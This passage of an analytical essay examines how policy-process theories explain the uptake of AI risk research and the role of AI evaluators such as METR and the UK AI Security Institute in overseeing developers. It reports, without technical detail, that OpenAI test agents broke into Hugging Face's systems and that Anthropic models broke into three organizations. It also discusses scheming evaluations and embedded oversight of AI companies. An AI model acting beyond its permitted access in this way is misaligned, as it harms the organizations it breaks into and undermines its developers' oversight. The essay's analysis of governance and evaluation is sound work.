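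To survive, an idea has to be technically feasible, meaning that someone could write it into a rule and make the rule work. It also has to fit the specialists' values. The specialists then try to guess whether it will cost too much, whether the public will tolerate it, and whether politicians will listen. A duty to report serious AI incidents does well on feasibility, because aviation regulators have run similar schemes for decades. A duty to prove that a model can never escape human control does badly, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

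The *politics stream* includes elections, changes of government, pressure from organized interests, and what Kingdon called the national mood. It determines whether the people in office want to act and whether they can.

Major change becomes likely when someone joins the three streams, a step Kingdon called *coupling*. A proposal can be attached to a problem it wasn't developed for. In Kingdon's account, advocates of urban mass transit first offered it as a solution to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and later to dependence on imported oil. People who invest time and reputation in attaching a proposal to a problem are called policy entrepreneurs. Kingdon thought they needed persistence and good connections but had limited power, and he compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

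A policy window is the short period in which coupling is possible. Some open on schedule, with an election, a budget or the expiry of a law, and others open after a disaster. A window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when they give up after failing to agree, when another event draws their attention away, or when a sympathetic minister leaves. Kingdon also found that some windows closed because nobody had an acceptable proposal ready.

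### What the theory predicts for AI risk analyses

An analysis of a harm that nobody has observed is at a disadvantage in the problem stream, because its author cannot point to an indicator or an event. Something else, such as a new product or an accident, usually has to draw officials' attention, and the author can't choose when. If the analysis offers only a diagnosis, or a remedy that specialists consider unworkable, officials have nothing to adopt, and the analysis is likely to fade when their attention moves on. A proposal that specialists have already criticized and revised can enter official rules quickly, as thresholds based on training computation did in 2023.

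The open letter of March 2023 fits this prediction reasonably well. It proposed a pause of at least six months, but no agency had clear authority to impose one, and most of the governments and companies that would have had to agree wanted the technology.

Weiss's knowledge creep, by contrast, can happen without a proposal. The Bletchley Declaration's language about control probably spread this way. Weiss's account is compatible with Kingdon's if "fade" means only that an issue drops off the agenda while people retain the ideas. But that definition makes Kingdon's prediction harder to test, because a diagnosis could change official vocabulary and still count as having faded.

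Kingdon also found that presidents and members of Congress mostly decided which problems got attention, while academics, consultants and staff had more influence over which solutions were considered. If AI policy works the same way, researchers should usually expect to achieve more by drafting a good clause than by publishing another warning. Different people may also write the analysis that worries officials and the analysis that supplies the rule, so crediting a law to the most famous warning that preceded it can be a mistake.

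### AI policy before and after ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, searched for Kingdon's elements in 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on AI.gov. He went through about 2,300 pages and labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. He did all the labeling himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

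Schiff classed nearly 96 percent of the focusing events in the documents as "traditional", such as technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests, which only ten documents mentioned. The press had covered wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes during those years, but the agencies rarely cited them. The label "traditional" is slightly misleading because it also includes concerns expressed by experts. A warning about extinction from Stephen Hawking would have counted as traditional, although Schiff found that such warnings hardly appeared either.

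Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents but was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. It tended to come up in introductions and mission statements. Cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research funding, access to data, and worker training made up just over half of the proposed solutions. The most common "problem" was that the country might fail to realize AI's benefits.

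Schiff uses Kingdon's criteria to suggest why so little of the ethical concern became policy. Privacy did relatively well, perhaps because engineers can offer technical fixes for it. Proposals to reduce inequality may have gone beyond what American policymakers found acceptable. He has good evidence on feasibility from a 2019 federal plan for AI standards. The plan reported wide agreement that standards should cover ethics, but expressed doubt that the science was good enough to write them.

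For most of the other proposals, Schiff's only measure of feasibility or acceptability was whether agencies took them up. The reasoning can therefore become circular, because the only evidence that a proposal was unacceptable is that it failed. He calls these explanations preliminary and mentions others, including a lack of skilled policy entrepreneurs. His results do show a concern that agencies often repeated but seldom attached to a specific measure, and Kingdon would expect attention to fade in that situation. But Schiff combined five years of documents, so his results cannot show whether attention faded.

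Two years after the last of those documents, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity changed how the British government approached AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government left AI to existing regulators and promised to favor innovation. By November it had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

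If Cheung is right, a focusing event does not have to injure anyone. In 2023 no AI disaster had occurred, but the release of a popular product was enough to make an old worry urgent. This is encouraging for people who write about future harms. However, the government adopted a summit and a testing institute, which needed no legislation and cost little by the industry's standards, and did not pass a law to restrain developers.

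Cheung studied the role of ideas, but other things had also changed. Sunak had become prime minister in October 2022 and wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, a change that belongs in Kingdon's politics stream. The models had also become much more capable, so ministers may have reacted to their own experience of using them as much as to anyone's framing of the danger. These explanations are hard to separate with evidence from only one country and one year.

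### Three earlier crises

In March 2026 the London think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which in effect turns Kingdon's theory into advice. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China are competing, smaller powers want access to the technology, and companies know more than regulators. They argue that a crisis could change that for a while. They used interviews and published sources to compare three crises that had produced different kinds of response.

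The first was the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers they already had. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital, and, in the United States, passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that reform went furthest where institutions already existed. At least one reform also built on an existing proposal. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, called for a federal agency to police consumer loans, and Congress created one through Dodd-Frank in 2010.

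In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked people out of their files, spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. The British government then centralized its response to cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction.

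COVID-19 harmed far more people than WannaCry, causing an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments mostly improvised. Wilkinson and colleagues blame a weak World Health Organization, distrust of experts, and disputes over where the virus came from. They consider the pandemic agreement that countries later adopted too weak to count as a durable system.

They infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its nature is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers equally, it falls in a field where people respect technical experts, and suitable institutions already exist. They mainly advise preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, such as the plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

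The advice seems sensible, but the evidence for the four conditions is thin. Wilkinson and colleagues drew the conditions from the same three cases they use to illustrate them, and they knew how each case had ended when they chose it. The conditions also separate the cases less cleanly than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. COVID-19 hurt every major power too. People understood how panic spread between banks in 2008 but disagreed about who or what had caused the crisis, and the official American inquiry split three ways on that question in 2011. The report also includes no draft agreements that went unused, which would be a useful comparison.

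### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). AI risk researchers had warned for years about systems acting outside their developers' limits, and officials could now cite a case.

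If Kingdon is right, officials should have responded mostly with proposals that already existed. The table covers the main official responses up to October 7.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | Did the proposal predate the breach? | Did the breach move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27 | The EU postpones duties for high-risk AI systems | Yes, by eight months | No |
| By August 31 (end of session) | California's legislature passes auditing laws | Yes, since at least 2024 | Possibly |
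| September 5–11 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | No, it concerns the breach itself | Yes |
| September 14 | A British parliamentary committee calls for an AI bill | Yes | No clear sign |
| September 25 | The US announces an AI incident channel with China | Yes, in outline | Possibly |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Yes, in its main parts | Probably, with later events |
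| September 30 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI companies | Yes, it was already under way | It did not start it |
| October 4 | Trump names a head for a new "Super Intelligence Force" | Unclear | Unclear |

Auditing was an old idea in California. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. In 2025 legislators removed a similar clause from SB 53, a narrower law on AI transparency, before the final vote. In even-numbered years, the state's legislators normally introduce bills by February and must finish by August 31, so bills from the 2026 session existed in some form before July. The breach may still have won them votes or made a veto harder. Comparing the bills' text and their opponents' positions before and after July 16 would help show whether it did.

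The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force. Companies had already promised President Biden in 2023 that outsiders would test their models, so outside scrutiny was not a new idea. The Hugging Face breach alone does not seem to have persuaded Trump, since Axios quoted him in mid-September, two months after it, as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the time he signed, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also broken into three organizations during tests, its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had reported further incidents. Any of these could have mattered more than the Hugging Face breach. The politics stream also helps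 to explain the accord's form, because a president who opposed binding rules could accept voluntary ones.

The FTC investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). It can look like a reaction to the breach because an official confirmed it to Reuters ten weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Of everything in the table, only Hawley's investigation clearly happened because of the breach, and an investigation is a standard tool that a senator can use without waiting for specialists to develop anything.

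The breach's effect on policy is harder to detect outside the United States. The EU's postponement went ahead two weeks after the attack, but it had been proposed in November 2025 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law, but a government update a week earlier had listed no bill on advanced models. The channel with China resembles the emergency channels between governments that Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended in March, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But there is no evidence that anyone negotiating it had read their report, and the hotline was already a well-known precedent.

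Kingdon's account fits this record well, since nearly every measure was based on an earlier proposal. The conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues set out before the breach also fit fairly well. The direct victim was a single company, no international body had clear responsibility, and after twelve weeks no binding international rules have followed. However, the policy window may still be open, and several rival theories would also have predicted domestic activity and weak international agreements.

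### Windows that appear only afterwards

The record in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any policy has a precursor if someone searches hard enough. Kingdon held that new policies recombine familiar elements, and the record could test that claim only if we could say in advance what would qualify as a new proposal.

The idea of a policy window is also hard to test. When a government adopts a proposal after an event, an analyst can say that a window opened, and if the proposal fails, the analyst can say that the window was too short, the policy entrepreneur too clumsy or the politics stream not ready. No outcome can contradict the theory unless somebody specifies beforehand how to recognize an open window.

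The launch of ChatGPT shows how much room this leaves for different interpretations. In Cheung's account, the alarm that followed led the British government to take AI risk more seriously. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) applies Kingdon's framework to generative AI and treats the launch as a focusing event that helped the largest technology companies gain power. Both could be true, but a theory that fits either result equally well would not have helped anyone in December 2022 predict which would follow.

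The streams may not be separate either. In AI, the same small group of people often builds the models, measures their dangers, proposes the rules and meets ministers. When a company publishes a risk assessment together with a recommended policy, the problem and the solution are already joined, so coupling doesn't explain how they came together. A recent preprint, *The Death of Policy Process Theories?*, questions Kingdon's theory and its main rivals more generally, on the grounds that they assume that people produce political information, that identifiable gatekeepers filter it, and that it refers to verifiable events. A convincing fake video of an AI accident would violate all these assumptions and could still open a policy window.

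Some of the theory's problems come from how researchers use it. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 311 articles that applied the theory between 2000 and 2013, covering 65 countries and 22 policy areas, and found that they did not define or measure its core concepts consistently. This makes their results hard to combine. Cairney and Jones then read 41 applications closely, most of them from a list that a leading advocate of the theory had compiled to show it at its best. Few connected their findings to wider policy theory, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Cairney and Jones say this is because a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of chapters. The two reviews are not independent, since Michael Jones worked on both.

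Defenders reply that the theory is meant to describe which conditions make change more likely, not to predict individual decisions, and that it allows for luck. Cairney and Jones themselves value its flexibility because it gives people who study very different governments a common language. Others have tried to make it testable. Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer, in *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), proposed that a problem opens a window when it threatens policymakers' chances of re-election. An analyst can use polls to check for such a threat before knowing whether a law passed. Some windows are also scheduled in advance, so they can be identified without hindsight.

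The reply defends the theory as a guide to what to look for and as a reason to have a draft ready. It is a weaker defense of the many articles that explain a single law by saying that three streams came together, because that often just restates that the law passed.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied change across whole policy areas. Their theory of *punctuated equilibrium*, which grew partly out of Kingdon's work, is that policy stays nearly the same for long periods and occasionally changes a lot at once. Officials can attend to only a few issues, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists who share a settled view. When attention suddenly shifts to an issue, those groups lose control of it. Much of the evidence comes from budgets. Most yearly changes in American spending categories are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer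 than in a bell curve.

Baumgartner and Jones disagree with Kingdon mainly about softening up, the slow process of making ideas acceptable. Kingdon thought that even a sudden-looking reform usually needed years of this preparation among specialists. Baumgartner and Jones argue that advocates can sometimes skip it by moving an issue to a different institution, or *venue*, where people are less attached to existing policy. Cairney and Jones note that radical ideas can win this way.

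If Baumgartner and Jones are right, even an AI risk analysis that diagnoses a problem without proposing a solution can matter a great deal, provided it changes the general picture of what AI is. The agencies in Schiff's documents treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity that the country might miss. A picture of AI as a danger would bring in security officials and heads of government, who had no earlier AI policy to defend. The British shift in 2023 looks rather like this. The prime minister's office took up a subject that technology and business officials had mostly handled, and within eight months Britain had a new institute.

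But even the institute had a precursor. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* proposed that governments build the capacity to measure AI systems themselves. So Kingdon's theory better explains why governments chose testing institutes rather than, say, licenses for developers. Punctuated equilibrium better explains the speed of the change and its spread to several governments at once, though neither theory could have predicted the year.

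### Advocacy coalitions and the parties

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the *advocacy coalition framework* from the late 1980s. It describes policymaking as a long contest between coalitions of officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. Members of a coalition share basic beliefs about a policy area and work together for a decade or more. They defend those beliefs but give way on details, such as the wording of a reporting rule. An outside shock can shift power between coalitions, but only if one of them exploits it. The framework explains why the same event or report leaves committed opponents as far apart as before, which Kingdon's framework largely leaves out.

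Until recently, AI was too new for settled coalitions. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 to early 2022, just before coalitions began to form along party lines. Of the 129 respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern.

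The parties diverged on remedies. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Republicans also gave far more weight to the views of private companies. They disagreed even more about police use of AI, with 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans saying that the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they may have been unusually interested in AI, so the contrast between questions is more informative than any single figure.

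The bills the researchers followed included one in Idaho in 2019 on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped that requirement but kept one that opened the software to public inspection, and the amended bill passed unanimously. Its most active supporter was the trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened. In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with the insurance industry on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. Yet in 2022 a stricter Colorado bill, on facial recognition, won some Republican votes. It covered schools as well as the police, and six academics gave evidence for it.

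A policy entrepreneur can present a question about AI as one about criminal justice, education or consumer protection. The researchers call this *subsystem shopping*. Each choice brings different allies and existing disputes. Kingdon described entrepreneurs as looking for a problem to attach to a proposal, but here they also choose the field in which the proposal will be debated. They can do so only while nobody is sure which field AI belongs to.

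The sample includes only bills that passed, so it omits any that failed because of partisanship, and none of the cases involved catastrophic risk. Still, the pattern suggests that an analysis presenting loss of control as a new technical problem would have met less partisan resistance in those years than one about racial bias, and that this advantage shrinks when the proposed policy goes beyond disclosure.

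The researchers see signs of partisan sorting since 2022, both in public opinion and in the removal of "safety" from the federal AI Safety Institute's name. But the response to the breach does not follow party lines neatly. Hawley, who is investigating OpenAI, and the president, who promised on September 29 that he would never "stifle" AI, are both Republicans.

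## What do organizations placed between researchers and decision-makers change?

When a policy window opens, someone needs to have a workable proposal and be able to explain it to officials who have not read the research. A single policy entrepreneur can do this for a while, but some organizations do it permanently. The National Research Council notes that seeing researchers and policymakers as two communities has led people to try translating research and brokering between the two. The idea of translation comes from medicine, where the aim is to get laboratory findings to patients. Brokers also take policymakers' questions back to researchers.

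The main brokers for AI risk analyses are organizations that test AI models, including government institutes in Britain and the United States and the American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside AI companies.

### Boundary work, objects and organizations

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term *boundary work* for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from other activities. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more authority and public money for science. Tyndall described science as practical and based on experiment when his rivals were clergymen, but as pure inquiry that needed no practical use when they were engineers. Gieryn concluded that people draw the boundary where it suits them.

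In AI risk too, criticism meant to improve research can be used to dismiss it as unscientific. In a July 2025 paper, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute criticized "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly work against its developers. They said many of these evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, as some studies of ape language had in the 1970s, and they wanted better tests. But David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, took the paper as proof that the evaluations were designed to grab headlines, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

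People on different sides of a boundary can still cooperate. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed how in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted data on how animals adapt to their surroundings, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They didn't have to agree on a purpose, because they could all use the same specimens and standard forms for recording where an animal was caught. Star and Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*. Each group can use them in its own way, but they are stable enough for everyone to recognize.

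A test result can be a boundary object too. Suppose a test finds that a model helps beginners with several steps of making a pathogen. A researcher can treat the result as a measurement, a company as a reason to add a safeguard, and a minister as a reason to ask what the company has done.

Around 2000 the political scientist David Guston combined these ideas and set three criteria for a *boundary organization*. It gives people a place, and sometimes an incentive, to make objects that both researchers and decision-makers can use. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. It is accountable to each side separately. His first case was the office that handled patents at the US National Institutes of Health. Patents gave scientists credit and royalties, and gave politicians visible returns on public money. Guston thought being accountable to both sides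 kept such an organization stable, because it would lose one side's support if it favored the other.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

In 2003 David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, including Guston, argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* that knowledge is more likely to influence action when its users and the other people affected see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Knowledge is salient if it is relevant to the user's decision, credible if the evidence and arguments are technically believable, and legitimate if the process that produced it was fair to people with different interests and values.

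Cash and colleagues thought that effective organizations communicate, translate and mediate. Communication has to be regular and go both ways. Translation is needed because experts and officials often use the same words differently. A researcher might use "loss of control" to mean a model copying itself to another server, while a minister might use it to mean a company ignoring its regulator. Mediation means settling conflicts over who takes part, what counts as evidence and who sees the drafts.

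Improving one of the qualities can damage another. If a government asks AI companies to help write a risk analysis, the result will probably fit their systems better, but campaigners may consider it biased. If only academics write it, they may answer a question that no ministry has asked. Consulting everyone affected makes the process fairer but may delay the analysis until after the vote.

The evidence came from case studies of environmental and development problems, such as El Niño forecasts, European air pollution and the depletion of a large aquifer under the Great Plains. The researchers generally knew which efforts had succeeded when they judged how salient, credible and legitimate each one was. These qualities are also perceptions, and an official who has already acted on an analysis has good reason to remember it as relevant and sound. The survey by Landry and colleagues had the same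 problem. When an analysis fails, a critic can nearly always find one quality that it lacked. In a fair test, officials would rate a set of analyses before anyone acted on them.

The theory is also difficult to apply to AI risk because nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe against what happens. A farmer can compare an El Niño forecast with the rain that falls that season, so the forecasters can earn credibility. Officials have to judge an AI forecast partly by who wrote it and how, so an unfair process also makes the content harder to believe.

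### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly to reduce its dependence on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. Committees requested studies, and the staff assembled a panel of academics, business people and campaigners to criticize the drafts of each one. The reports usually set out options without recommending one, so members with opposing views could use the same document.

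OTA therefore met all of Guston's criteria. It produced about 750 reports in just over two decades, and several European parliaments set up similar offices. Its direct effect on laws is harder to establish. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. But unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban.

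In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) stayed neutral as a strategy for survival. The agency served many committees, and either party could turn against it. Neutrality also slowed its work, and a full assessment often took longer than the debate it was meant to inform. OTA therefore gave up some salience in return for credibility and legitimacy.

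In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Critics said it was slow and duplicated the work of other bodies, and some Republicans resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defense program. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed that September. Its neutrality may have made it easier to cut, since no faction had won a political fight with its help.

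The closure also shows how loosely the three qualities can be applied. European parliaments had copied OTA because they thought it useful, yet an analyst could still say that it closed because it lacked salience. Its reports may have been good enough to use without winning it enough votes to keep it open.

### Guston's criteria applied to AI

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the early British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that work on advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The British and American institutes have since changed their names. Unlike them, METR is private. The EU's AI Office does some similar work to the institutes but also enforces a law.

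| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Safety Institute, 2023; renamed February 2025 | AI Safety Institute, 2023; renamed June 2025 | Part of another nonprofit, 2022; separate since December 2023 |
| Mandate | Test advanced models and research their risks | Test models, develop voluntary standards, act as industry's contact in government | Test models and assess developers' safety claims |
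| Early funding | About £100 million | $10 million for 2024–25 | Donations |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Answers to | Ministers | The Commerce Department | Its own board |

All three clearly meet the criterion of making objects that both sides can use. The institutes' work centers on safety evaluations, and developers report some of the results in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, METR and others, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", wording that leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

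METR also writes its own reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR said the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The criterion of involving people from both sides is harder to apply. Ian Hogarth and Paul Christiano came to the British and American institutes from outside government. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR. She told TIME for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she founded it partly because she thought a neutral organization should develop evaluations. The government institutes mix researchers with civil servants, but METR is mainly a research organization outside government that works with officials, for example under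 a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Much of the staff movement is between developers and evaluators, whereas Guston had in mind the boundary between science and politics.

None of the three fully meets the criterion of answering to both researchers and decision-makers. Ministers can change the British institute's work, and when they renamed it in 2025 they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute changed its name and priorities under a new administration. Both institutes care about their reputations among researchers, but no scientific body has the authority over them that their governments have. METR depends on donors for money and on developers for access, and can lose either, but it does not answer to politicians.

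METR lists the British institute among its funders, so if both reach the same conclusion about a model, an official should probably give their agreement somewhat less weight than two independent opinions.

### Developers as suppliers, users and judges

Guston's account has two sides, but AI policy adds a third: the developers, who own what researchers need to study. Developers supply the models, the training records and often the computing power. They also use the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Developers can also control the assessments by choosing the evaluators, limiting what they examine or deciding what they may publish.

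Early on, developers had nearly all the control. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings to outsiders, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the decision to release a model.

In a public review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said that such surveys seldom get well-calibrated answers. The review is good evidence that METR will criticize a company it depends on, but it would be evidence of uptake only if Anthropic changed its analysis or a decision as a result.

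METR's willingness to criticize has not satisfied everyone. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot check the company because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research center where it works also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

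Gyges's comparison with accountants also partly favors METR, because companies normally pay their own auditors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models heavily for free, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, adds that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, because it could not follow the developers' increasingly technical safety arguments without them. The people best able to judge a model are often those whom outsiders have most reason to consider too close to its makers, which is the trade-off between credibility and legitimacy that Cash and colleagues described.

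Legitimacy also depends on workers, rival companies and the public, who bear some of the risk but have no say in how a developer and an evaluator divide the work. They may consider an arrangement unfair even if the developer and evaluator both consider it fair.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. METR had argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, so the case for earlier access already existed when the breach happened.

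On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise.

Six days later Anthropic announced its first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for access or reporting. Anthropic itself will pay Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI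 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. It also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on October 15, goes further. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant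 control over what reviewers published.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic. METR will examine OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no veto on findings; narrow redactions |
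| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; redactions possible |
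| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The METR project is also narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as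 OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said on social media that the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

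More access would not solve every problem. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Six people at Anthropic could face the same difficulty if they have to review a whole company.

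Amodei's comparison with banks omits that bank examiners work for a public authority that can penalize the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect. In Guston's terms, embedding gives evaluators better access to the developer but does not make them answerable to any government.

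### More uptake, or only for testable risks?

There is a good argument that intermediaries increase uptake. Canadian officials who had links with researchers used more research, and a testing body maintains such links when AI is out of the news. It can also supply the indicators that most AI risk analyses lack. An official can't monitor an essay's claim that AI could help terrorists make weapons, but can monitor test results showing that each new model gives more help than the last. Dangerous-capability evaluations spread among developers and governments partly because they made a claimed risk measurable.

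The embedding commitments count as uptake because two companies changed their practices in a way that evaluators had asked for. But it is hard to say how much credit the evaluators deserve, since the commitments followed a serious breach and came during a campaign for regulation. There is much less evidence that test results have changed decisions about particular models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on those decisions.

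The opposing argument is that these bodies direct attention to whatever they can test. An evaluator can ask a model to write malicious code, but no test of a single model can show whether competition will push companies to skip precautions, or whether AI will concentrate power in a few hands. Araujo and colleagues report that critics of the first institutes had a similar worry, that specializing in safety could mean neglecting fairness and bias. Testing may also create false confidence, since an official may read "we found no dangerous behavior" as "the model is safe". In 2024 Barnes and other researchers worried that governments were relying on safety tests that did not exist yet.

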